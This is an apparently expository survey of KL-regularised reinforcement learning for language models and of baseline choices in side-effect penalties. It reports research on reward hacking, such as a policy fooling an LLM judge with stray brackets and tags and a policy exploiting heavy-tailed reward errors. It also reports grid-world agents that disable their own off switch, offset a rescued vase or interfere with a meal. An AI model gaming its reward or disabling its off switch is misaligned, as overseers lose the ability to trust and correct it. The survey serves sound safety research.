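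Suppose one reference policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and another gives them 0, 0.1 and 0.9. With equal weights, their normalised geometric mean gives B a probability of 1, although each reference gives it a probability of only 0.1. This happens because a response has zero probability in the mean if any reference gives it zero probability.

*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) also considers the forward KL divergence, KL(π₀ ‖ π), which swaps the two policies. The references then combine into their ordinary average, which gives probabilities of 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45 in this example. A response therefore has nonzero probability in the combined reference if any individual reference gives it nonzero probability.

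Swapping the policies also changes the price of a rare response. For a single reference policy, the solution becomes

π₁(y) = β · π₀(y) / ( λ − r(y) ),

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Take the earlier case of a single right answer with a reference probability of one in a million and β = 0.1. The usual penalty leaves it at about 2 per cent, but the forward penalty raises it to about 90 per cent. The forward KL divergence mainly charges for abandoning what the reference policy often does, and charges little for doing something new. That helps with rare good answers, but it offers equally little protection against rare bad ones that the reward model overrates.

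### High scores close to the reference policy

Anchoring is partly a safety measure, because a policy that stays close to a harmless reference should not be able to exploit any mistakes in the reward model much. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this protection can fail completely. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

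The reward can be modelled as true quality plus an error. A problem arises if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) with a > 0. The KL penalty for a rare response depends on the logarithm of its rarity. With a heavy tail, this logarithm grows more slowly than the score, so a policy can gain a lot of reward for a small KL penalty by very occasionally giving a response with an extremely high score.

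The table shows this for two distributions of scores under the reference policy. In each row, the new policy raises the total probability of scores above t to the level shown and otherwise behaves like the reference.

| Chance of a score above t under the reference policy | t | New chance of a score above t | Gain in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ (heavy tail) | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 |
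| 1/t³ (heavy tail) | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.0003 |
| e^(−t) (light tail) | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 9.9 |
| e^(−t) (light tail) | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the same gain in average score requires less KL divergence as t grows. So for any target average score and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit. If true quality is light-tailed, a policy with a very small KL divergence from the reference has almost the same average quality as the reference, so almost all of its gain in score is error. The proof also applies to language models because the score depends only on the finished text.

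The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, the reward and the KL divergence are both more likely to grow without limit, which might still improve true quality. They think the failure is more likely when developers cap the KL divergence or keep adjusting β to hit a target. In those cases, once the average score is large, the policy gains more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by keeping its ordinary responses good.

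The catastrophe can't occur when the reward is bounded, as it is with right-or-wrong rewards and PAR. But bounding the reward can introduce its own error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent with clipped rewards, which would have no incentive to avoid making a huge loss even larger.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, the larger model's scores looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. It was unclear whether its scores on random tokens were heavy-tailed. A search for high-scoring token sequences found none worth exploiting. Using the best one 1 per cent of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of more than 13. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't exclude worse cases.

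A KL penalty can fail even when true quality and reward-model error are both light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty increases true quality without limit in this case if quality is unbounded, but their proof also requires quality and error to be independent. If the reward model judges very good and very bad responses perfectly but makes large errors on mediocre ones, the highest scores can all go to mediocre responses, even if the errors average zero at every level of quality. Earlier experiments found that true quality falls under heavy optimisation, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that real errors depend on quality. They conclude that the KL penalty can't be the only reason training with imperfect reward models has worked.

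A later paper, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), replaces the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence of order α > 1. For α = 2, this is

log Σ π(y)² / π₀(y),

which punishes a large ratio between the policies much more severely. In the two heavy-tailed rows of the table, it is about 11.5 and 18.4, so the exploit gets more expensive as t grows. The paper proves that a limit on the Rényi divergence also limits the gain in reward for a class of distributions called sub-Weibull. These include some heavy tails but not the 1/t³ tail in the table. (For that tail and α = 2, the limit follows from the finite variance of the scores.) This stops the score from growing without bound, but doesn't ensure that the remaining gain reflects true quality.

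### When the reference policy only imitates people

Even with well-behaved rewards, the reference policy may be less trustworthy than it seems. Developers would like to keep the trained policy close to how careful people behave, but they can only keep it close to a model that imitates people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to that model doesn't keep a policy close to the people.

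Suppose people never take a certain action and the imitator gives it a probability of 1 per cent. Imitation training minimises KL(people ‖ imitator), and this mistake raises that divergence by only about 0.01. But a policy identical to the imitator has an infinite KL divergence from the people, because it sometimes takes that action. If the action earns a high reward, reinforcement learning can make it much more common.

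Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which predicts people's behaviour as AIXI predicts its environment, giving simpler hypotheses more weight. One hypothesis is that people behave normally until some unprecedented event and then act to maximise the agent's reward. Past data can't count against this hypothesis, because it has so far made the same predictions as the ordinary hypothesis that people will keep behaving normally. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, the hypothesis gets about a millionth of the ordinary one's weight, and a policy can follow it with a KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats.

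The policy incurs this KL penalty only once, no matter how long it then maximises reward. More training data helps very little, because simple but unprecedented events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions after enormous amounts of training.

One experiment tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The trained policy played a teacher in a chat, and the unmodified model played the student. After each of the student's replies, the policy received a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply sounded. Each episode lasted 256 tokens, with a total KL budget of 10 or 20.

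With a KL budget of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and an empty reply earned a reward of 0.5 because it counted as neutral. The policy used most of its budget on the first few silences, after which the imitator also predicted more silence. With a budget of 10, the policy moved in the same direction with moderate success. This budget roughly corresponds to behaviour that the imitator would show once in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would respond to a student with repeated silence. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the original model to the policies with budgets of 10 and 20 in 85 and 89 per cent of cases respectively.

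The reward's zero point contributed to this result. Every reply earned at least 0 and an empty one earned 0.5, so the policy gained by fitting as many empty turns as possible into an episode, like the mathematics model that padded its solutions with tiny steps. If neutral replies had earned 0, empty replies would have earned nothing. The experiment still shows that a modest KL budget is enough to redirect an imitator into simple behaviour that people would rarely produce. It also shows why total divergence matters more than divergence per token, since silence was at least as frequent in longer chats with the same total budget.

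Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory. The theorem relies on reward maximisation itself being simple to describe, but silence is simple for reasons other than maximising reward. The ideal imitator is also not a realistic learning algorithm.

They don't blame the KL divergence in particular. If the limit were on total variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences between probabilities, only reward-maximising actions would become more likely, even with a perfectly trustworthy reference policy. A finite KL divergence at least guarantees that anything impossible under the reference policy stays impossible.

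One proposal is to use a pessimistic imitator as the reference policy. The imitator keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about how people behave and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. The minimums for all the actions usually add up to less than one, and the agent can use the remaining probability to ask a person for help. If the set includes the true description of people's behaviour, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than people do, so a limit on the KL divergence from the imitator also limits the divergence from people.

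In theory, requests for help become rare over time, but nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues have not tested it. Where a mistake could be catastrophic, they hesitate to recommend approximating it with a handful of models, because all of the models might overlook the same possibility. A policy kept this close to human behaviour would also be less able to outperform people.

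## Fixing, moving or removing the reference policy

A developer who uses a KL penalty can also choose how long to keep the same reference policy. Keeping the starting model as the reference holds the policy near that model throughout training. Replacing the reference with recent copies of the policy holds the policy near only those copies. Dropping the penalty altogether leaves only the limit on each update.

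*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) distinguishes the reference policy from the "old" policy, which training periodically refreshes. Clipping limits change relative to the old policy, so it doesn't limit the total change over many refreshes. If clipping lets a token become 1.2 times as likely before each refresh, fifty refreshes can make that token about 9,000 times as likely.

### How the stages add up

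Suppose training solves the KL-regularised objective exactly, makes the solution the new reference policy, and starts again with the same rewards and the same β. Each stage multiplies the probabilities by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales them, so after k stages,

πₖ(y) = π₀(y) · exp( k · r(y) / β ) / Zₖ,

where Zₖ makes the probabilities add up to one. A single stage with a penalty of β/k has the same solution, as Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The table applies the formula to the three responses from the first section, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1.

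| Stages completed | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | KL divergence from the previous reference | KL divergence from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.27 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.83 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.22 |

The penalty limits the drift in each stage but not the total drift. In the fifth stage, the penalty applies to a divergence of only 0.01, although the policy's divergence from the starting model is 2.22.

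Resets also remove the cap that a bounded reward puts on the probability of rare responses. In the earlier example, where the single right answer had a reference probability of one in a million, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gave that answer about 2 per cent of the time. After a second stage, the figure is 99.8 per cent. Resets amplify a rare bad answer in the same way if the reward model overrates it.

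### Prolonged training at NVIDIA

A fixed reference can stall a long training run. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model at NVIDIA for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They observed that the KL term could come to dominate the loss as training went on, so that the policy hardly changed any more.

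This is surprising at first, because β was only 0.0001. The way they estimated the divergence may partly explain it. For each sampled token, they used w − log w − 1, where w is the token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current one. If a token's probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.0001 and the policy happens to sample it, w is 5,000. That one token adds about 0.5 to the penalty after multiplication by β and before averaging.

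They remedied this with a hard reset whenever validation scores fell or stopped improving. Each reset replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the policy and cleared the optimiser's stored state, such as its running averages of past gradients. Extending the first run led to a sharp drop on competitive programming problems. Validation scores improved again after a reset with otherwise unchanged settings.

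Over eight runs, the model gained 14.7 points on mathematics, 13.9 on coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Resets don't explain all of these gains, because between the later runs the team also added training data, penalised responses that never ended, changed the number of responses per prompt and lengthened the context. Some of the gain on puzzles came from learning to put answers between the right tags. The step from the first run to the second is the clearest evidence that resets helped, but even there the problem may have been the optimiser's state rather than the reference policy.

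### Training without a KL penalty

Many developers of reasoning models drop the penalty. When a program checks the answers, there is no learned reward model that could become less accurate as the policy moves away from familiar text. The policy may also need to change a lot to learn long chains of reasoning. Dropping the reference model also saves computation. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that the reference model has to process every sampled response in full. The saving can be modest, though. In one of Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, generating the responses took 7.4 seconds per update, while the update itself took 0.06 seconds.

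Four leading open-weight models of 2025 have different recipes, but none of the recipes ties the policy to one fixed reference throughout reinforcement learning. Ackermann and colleagues report that GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped the penalty and that Kimi K2 kept one. According to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), Kimi K2's reference is the current policy, and DeepSeek-R1's training resets the reference periodically.

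*CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a model for catalytic materials, keeps its supervised version as a fixed reference to prevent its language from degrading and its formats from drifting. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) gradually trains a model to reason in a new language and resets the reference late in training, when the old one no longer suits the task. Removing the reset and the penalty together lowered performance substantially, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

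*Scaling Up RL* argues that dropping the penalty mainly suits models that have had no supervised fine-tuning. NVIDIA's starting model could already write coherent reasoning, and a small penalty helped keep its entropy from collapsing.

The source of the reward matters at least as much. Ackermann and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on grade-school maths problems, with answers checked by a rule in one condition and judged by a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, which was given the correct answer, in the other. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

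| Source of the reward | Model size (parameters) | Before training | No penalty | Fixed KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 |
| Language model | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 |
| Language model | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 |

Without a penalty, the policy learned to fool the judge with surplus brackets and invented tags, and the larger model lost almost all of its ability to solve the problems. With the rule, the penalty did not help, and it lowered the smaller model's score by about eight points. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune β for this experiment, so a weaker penalty might have lowered the score less.

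### Resets against a weaker penalty

If resets only weakened the penalty, lowering β would work just as well. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. A large reward model served as the true reward, so reward hacking could be measured directly. It labelled pairs of summaries, a smaller reward model learned from these labels, and the policy trained on the smaller model's scores. In the condition with resets, the reference policy was replaced with the current policy every 200 updates. The table gives the percentage of comparisons with reference summaries that each policy won, according to the large reward model.

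| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 17.8 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

They tuned β for the smaller Pythia model, trying values from 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed reference and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets. They also compared a fixed reference at β = 0.06 with resets at β = 0.3, because five stages at 0.3, each solved exactly, reach the same policy as one at 0.06. After 1,200 updates, the two policies scored similarly on the small reward model, but the policy trained with resets scored considerably higher on the large one.

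A schedule of progressively weaker penalties imitates resets more closely. It keeps the starting model as the reference but divides β by i in stage i, so each stage has the same ideal solution as it would with resets. The schedule did better than a constant β but worse than resets.

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the path training takes. Reward hacks often sit on sharp peaks, where a slight change to the policy lowers the score sharply. For example, an odd piece of formatting may fool a judge when almost identical text would not. In the Pythia run, the gradient grew after each reset and shrank once the reward had levelled off. As it shrank, the policy moved to a flatter region, where the small reward model judged its responses more accurately. A reset makes that region the new anchor, whereas the schedule keeps pulling the policy towards the starting model with decreasing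 strength.

The supporting proof assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, which don't fit text very well. Longer stages worked better, which is stronger evidence for the explanation, although 400 updates per stage took too much compute.

There is also some doubt about whether the end points matched. Zhang and Ba (2026) point out in *EMA Policy Gradient* that the original GRPO's estimate of the KL term, w − log w − 1, has the gradient of the swapped divergence, KL(π₀ ‖ π), when it is part of the loss. Successive stages with that divergence don't combine into one stage with β/k. Ackermann and colleagues put a standard library's KL estimate in the loss, so the equivalence may not hold exactly for their runs. It also fails if 200 updates are too few to solve a stage.

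The large advantage of resets did not carry over to a second task, following general instructions. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, resets won 49.2 per cent of comparisons and a fixed reference won 52.8. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the averages over three repetitions of the whole pipeline were 30.6 and 30.4 respectively.

### Coverage collapse

Huang and colleagues prove that the route can go wrong even without reward hacking. They study REINFORCE with exact average gradients and a separate parameter for each response, which rules out sampling noise and shared parameters as causes.

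With fresh samples, the earlier formula for the average change in a response's logit reduces to π(y) · (r(y) − V), where V is the policy's average reward. The logit of a common, good response can therefore rise faster than that of a rare, better one. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.10, a second has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 0.40, and fifty others each have a reward of 0 and a probability of 0.01. With a step size of 1 and no penalty, ten updates raise the average reward from 0.46 to 0.74, but the best response's probability falls from 0.10 to 0.05.

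The rarer a response becomes, the more slowly it recovers. If a response has a probability of one in a million and a reward 0.1 above the average, its logit rises by only 0.0000001 per update.

The fall is far more extreme in the problem that Huang and colleagues construct. The starting model gives the best response at least one time in six. Before the policy can settle within ε of the highest possible reward, the probability of the best response drops to about exp(−c/√ε) for some constant c, even as the average reward rises. The number of updates needed also grows exponentially as ε shrinks. Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse, with coverage meaning how readily a policy produces optimal responses. Reinforcement learning does much worse here than simple search, since drawing 25 responses from the starting model and keeping the best would find the optimal one about 99 per cent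 of the time.

A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent the collapse. To let the policy get within ε of the highest reward, the penalty's coefficient β must be of order ε. At β = 0.01, a fall in the best response's probability from 0.10 to one in a million raises its penalised reward by only about 0.12. The update then multiplies this increase by the response's tiny probability, so it has little effect. The penalty's effect weakened in the same way when Che and colleagues' models stopped answering questions.

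With resets, β can stay large because the policy can cover the distance in several stages. The best response gains probability at every stage if each one is exact, as C does in the table of stages. After k stages, the average reward is then below the maximum by at most β · log(N)/k, where N is the average number of samples the starting model needs to produce an optimal response.

Real training solves each stage only approximately. Huang and colleagues prove that almost the same bound holds, with 2N in place of N, if each stage ends close enough to its exact solution. For most prompts, the policy then always gives optimal responses at least half as often as the starting model did. Each stage must be solved very accurately. With N = 6 and ten stages, the KL divergence from each exact solution must be at most about 0.000008, and the theorem then guarantees the result for at least 72 per cent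 of prompts.

Huang and colleagues also bound the number of updates for simplified versions of PPO and GRPO. These bounds assume that training adjusts only a linear layer on top of fixed features, and that the reward is linear in the same features. Developers commonly take one to four gradient steps on each batch, which may be far too few to solve a stage. Huang and colleagues simulate the collapse in a small artificial problem, so it is unclear how often it happens in language models. They also leave open whether clipping alone could prevent it.

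### Moving averages

A reset changes the reference abruptly. Zhang and Ba instead move it slightly after every update, by making it an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's parameters:

reference ← η · reference + (1 − η) · policy,

with η between 0 and 1. If η is 0.99 and the policy moves steadily in one direction, the reference trails it by at most the distance that the policy covers in 100 updates. The penalty stops growing once this lag settles, so it limits how fast the policy moves but not how far.

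Too strong a penalty makes the policy swing back past its own reference. Zhang and Ba show that the lag stays stable if

α · β · λ < 1 + η,

where α is the learning rate and λ measures how strongly the policy responds to a change of parameters in the most sensitive direction. The derivation assumes that λ and the reward gradient change slowly.

The moving average, combined with a new estimator of the KL divergence, raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on olympiad problems from 50.8 to 53.9 per cent. A 3-billion-parameter model with a search engine improved from 29.7 to 45.8 per cent on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. These figures don't show how much the moving reference contributed. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that updates the reference periodically.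 It beat DAPO, a recipe without a KL penalty, by up to 6 points on AIME problems, but it also changes the clipping and the loss, so the reference's contribution is again unclear.

Moving the reference seems to matter little for DPO. When Ackermann and colleagues periodically updated it in a summarisation test, DPO's win rates changed by between −1.4 and +1.8 points. They suspect the effect is small because DPO has no separate reward model with sharp peaks to exploit.

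### Qualities that the reward doesn't measure

Most of this evidence concerns reward, accuracy and speed of learning. A fixed reference can also preserve qualities that the reward leaves out, such as fluency. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds instruction-following to these qualities. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that without a penalty, the objective doesn't involve the starting model, so new training can make the model lose earlier abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

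Under the exact solution, two responses with equal rewards keep their original odds through any number of stages, so resets don't by themselves harm a quality that doesn't affect the reward. But small differences in reward compound across stages. Suppose garbled solutions get 0.02 more reward than readable ones, perhaps because they are shorter and fit within the length limit more often. At β = 0.1, one stage multiplies the odds of a garbled solution by about 1.2, and fifty stages multiply them by about 22,000.

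Real training also has side effects, because responses share parameters and an update meant for one can change others. A penalty for moving away from a fixed reference keeps opposing any of these changes that it measures, while resetting the reference to the current model removes the penalty on changes made so far. Without a penalty, nothing in the objective opposes them. Even a fixed reference only protects behaviour that the training prompts bring out. A KL penalty computed on maths problems doesn't compare how the trained model and the reference respond to a dangerous request, so developers would have to test separately for any loss of safe behaviour.

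A developer could also penalise divergence from both the starting model and the latest reference. With a weight of w on the starting model and 1 − w on the latest reference, the earlier formula for several reference policies implies that repeated stages converge to

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y) / (wβ) ) / Z.

For β = 1 and w = 0.1, each stage has a strong penalty, but the total drift stops where it would under a fixed reference with β = 0.1. This keeps the short stages that resets rely on and restores a limit on total drift, at least when training solves each stage exactly.

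## The baseline state in impact penalties

An impact penalty compares two states of the world, rather than two policies as a KL penalty does. Developers use it to discourage side effects, which are unnecessary changes that an agent makes while doing its task. For example, a robot carrying a box across a room should not break a vase on the way, but its task reward probably ignores the vase, and no designer can list everything the robot should leave alone.

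Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore give the agent a total reward at each step of

(task reward) − β · d(actual state; baseline state).

The deviation d measures how far the actual state has moved from the baseline state, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike a ban, the penalty allows necessary damage, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. β should be low enough that the omelette's reward outweighs the penalty for the broken eggs, but high enough that the penalty for breaking a vase outweighs the few seconds a robot saves by walking through it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), among other works, distinguishes this baseline from a standard of performance, noting that the baseline serves to measure impact, not to judge how well the agent did.

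### Measuring the deviation

The common measures are based on reachability. The reachability of state y from state x is the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy achieves, where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y. With γ = 1, this is the highest probability of ever reaching y under any policy.

- Unreachability is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline state from the actual state.
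- Relative reachability looks at every possible state and averages how much harder each one is to reach from the actual state than from the baseline state. States that have become easier to reach count as zero.
- Attainable utility replaces the states with a set of reward functions, and averages the absolute change in the best return that the agent could earn on each. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, found that randomly generated reward functions work well enough.

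Suppose a room contains two vases, each either intact or broken, so the room has four possible states. With γ = 1 and both vases intact in the baseline state, breaking one vase puts two of the four states out of reach, for a relative reachability penalty of 0.5. Breaking both puts three out of reach, for a penalty of 0.75. The unreachability penalty is 1 in both cases, so it gives an agent that has broken one vase no reason to spare the other. If the other vase is broken in the baseline state, the relative reachability penalty for breaking the first is 0.25 instead of 0.5.

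### The starting state

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. It requires no simulation, and it works well when the agent is the only source of change. Otherwise, the penalty also applies to changes the agent didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands.

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small grid world that represents a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt moves one square after each of the agent's actions, carrying sushi towards a hungry person who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent has to reach a goal square, and it can get there just as fast whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can never return to any state that contains it. This is a large loss of reachability relative to the starting state, so the agent knocks the sushi off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour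 interference.

A later paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), turns the idea into a formal test. The test removes the task reward, leaving only the penalty. If some policy then does better than the default policy (such as doing nothing), the penalty creates an incentive to interfere. A starting-state baseline fails this test in the restaurant, because doing nothing lets the person eat and so incurs the penalty.

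### The state had the agent never acted

The inaction baseline simulates the environment from the start with the agent doing nothing at every step, and compares the actual state with the simulated state at the same time step. If the agent leaves a dish of sushi alone and a person eats it, the person also eats it in the simulation, so the agent incurs no penalty. Whether doing nothing is safe, or even well defined, is a separate problem.

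In a deterministic environment, an agent that does nothing matches this baseline exactly, so no other policy can have a lower penalty. Randomness complicates the comparison. Suppose a person walks through a room and knocks over a vase 10 per cent of the time. The agent shouldn't stop the person in those cases, or break the vase itself in the others. Random events therefore have to turn out the same way in the simulation as in the real run, and the 2020 paper says it is unclear how to arrange this outside simulated environments.

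The same paper measured the baseline's effect. Its agents received an extra reward for remaining able to complete possible future tasks, which discourages irreversible changes. Without a baseline, agents took the sushi, because some of those tasks might need it. The baseline removed this incentive by counting future tasks only to the extent that they would also be achievable after doing nothing. When agents approximated the extra reward with a neural network, adding the baseline reduced the average number of interferences per episode from 0.64 to 0.05 over 50 random seeds. It didn't change the rate of side effects in the other environments.

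However, the inaction baseline creates a different problem. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' grid worlds, a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. Because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, the agent incurs a penalty at every step after the rescue while the vase is intact. It does best by taking the vase off the belt, collecting the reward, and then putting the vase back to break, which is called offsetting.

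### The state had the agent skipped its last action

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting. It compares the actual state with the state that would have followed had the agent replaced only its last action with a noop. Each action then incurs a penalty once, when it can also earn a reward. After the agent rescues the vase, doing nothing incurs no penalty, and putting the vase back counts as a new change. Moving the baseline forward removes the penalty on changes already made, much as resetting the reference policy does in KL-regularised training.

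Taken literally, this comparison misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. When it hits the ground, it breaks whether or not the agent takes its latest action, so the agent never incurs a penalty.

The remedy is to simulate two futures, one from the actual state and one from the baseline state, with the agent doing nothing in both. The vase falls in one future and stays safe in the other, and the penalty depends on the difference. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later step, which is simple but misses anything that happens after that step. Krakovna and colleagues average over all later steps, with a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ on the state k steps ahead. At γ = 0.99, a vase that breaks after two steps counts 98 per cent as much as one that is already broken, and a vase that breaks after 100 steps counts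 37 per cent as much.

The table compares the baselines on simplified versions of the two belts. An episode lasts 20 steps, β is 1, and the deviation is 1 whenever the object is intact in one of the compared states and gone in the other. An undisturbed object reaches the end of the belt at step 5. If the agent takes the vase off the belt and puts it back, the vase breaks at step 7. For the stepwise baseline, the deviation depends on whether the object survives in the simulated futures.

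| Baseline | Penalty if the person eats the sushi | Penalty if the agent takes the sushi | Penalty if the agent keeps the vase safe | Penalty if the agent puts the vase back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 16 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Inaction from the start | 0 | 16 | 16 | 2 |
| Stepwise inaction with simulated futures | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Taking the sushi and keeping the vase safe have the same penalty in every row, because both stop a belt from destroying an object. With the starting-state baseline, the agent therefore protects the vase but also takes the sushi, which deprives the person of a meal. With the stepwise baseline, a modest task reward is enough to make rescuing the vase worthwhile, and the agent leaves the sushi alone when there is no such reward for taking it.

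### Results in small grid worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of baseline and measure. They trained agents for 10,000 episodes with tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for each action in each state. They averaged the results over 20 random seeds and scaled them so that the desired behaviour scores 1 and the unwanted behaviour scores 0. For each combination, they chose the best of eight values of β between 0.1 and 300, using a performance score hidden from the agent. A designer outside the laboratory would not have this score, so the successes are best cases.

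In the sushi belt environment, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility scored 0. The two routes to the goal are equally long, so even a weak penalty can determine which one the agent takes. All measures scored close to 1 with either inaction baseline.

Unreachability also passed with the starting-state baseline, but only because its penalty never varied. The starting state is unreachable whatever the agent does, so the penalty is always at its maximum of 1. Scaled by β, it subtracts the same amount, β, from the reward at every step, so it doesn't affect the choice between two equally long routes.

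On the vase belt, an agent without a penalty scored 0.98, and all measures did well with the starting-state and stepwise baselines. With the inaction baseline, discounted unreachability and relative reachability scored 0. Some versions that penalise only decreases were exceptions. With γ = 1, taking the vase off the belt puts no state out of reach, so the agent has no penalty to offset. Attainable utility sometimes avoided offsetting when it counted only decreases. Krakovna and colleagues think this was probably a convergence problem. When the measures also counted increases, agents put the vase back, because an intact vase makes more states reachable than a broken one.

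In a third environment, a box blocked the way to the goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushed the box permanently into a corner, while a slightly longer route left it movable. Neither push could be exactly undone, so the unreachability measure gave both the maximum penalty, and agents using it scored 0 with every baseline. Agents using relative reachability or attainable utility scored close to 1. The post *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* concludes that the choice of measure can mask problems with a baseline, but no choice of baseline can fix a measure that ignores how much damage the agent does.

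### The attainable-utility ablation

Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison by changing one part of their method at a time. They used five grid worlds, each designed to expose one fault, and 30 random reward functions. Most of the agents had a perfect model of the environment and planned nine steps ahead. In one grid world, Correction, the agent could disable its own off switch. Another, Offset, was the example of the vase on the conveyor belt. A third, Interference, tested whether the agent would stop a pallet on its way to a person.

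| Version | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, with stepwise baseline and simulated futures | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Starting-state baseline | Failed | Passed | Failed |
| Inaction baseline | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Penalty for decreases only | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| One-step comparison, learned without a model | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| No penalty | Failed | Passed | Passed |

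Every version with a penalty passed the other two tests, which involved pushing a crate into a corner and bumping into a person. The agent without a penalty failed both but passed Offset and Interference, so a badly chosen baseline caused misbehaviour that would not have occurred without a penalty.

### The off switch

In Correction, the episode ends early unless the agent disables the off switch within two steps. Being switched off reduces everything the agent could achieve, so disabling the switch increases attainable utility compared with doing nothing. A penalty for decreases alone therefore doesn't discourage the agent from disabling it. Penalising all changes does, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that this can also discourage desirable changes.

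The one-step comparison also fails because an agent that does nothing now can still disable its off switch at the next step. With a reward of 1 for every step in which the agent is on and a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250 and disabling it one step later is worth 249, so the penalty is only 1. If the simulated agent keeps doing nothing, it gets switched off and receives no more reward, and the penalty rises to nearly 250.

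Krakovna and colleagues ran the same test with the inaction and starting-state baselines. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch when relative reachability and attainable utility penalised only decreases, but not when they penalised all changes. The two studies' results differ for the starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues' agents left the switch alone, probably because disabling it is irreversible, while Turner and colleagues' agent left it alone only when β was above 1.

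In that set-up, an agent with β above 1 never finishes its task. Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by the total value of doing nothing. Every attainable utility drops to zero when an episode ends, so reaching the goal counts as losing everything and incurs a penalty of exactly β. The reward for the goal is 1, so the penalty exceeds it whenever β is above 1. As with ordinary rewards, the result depends on the implicit zero after the end of an episode.

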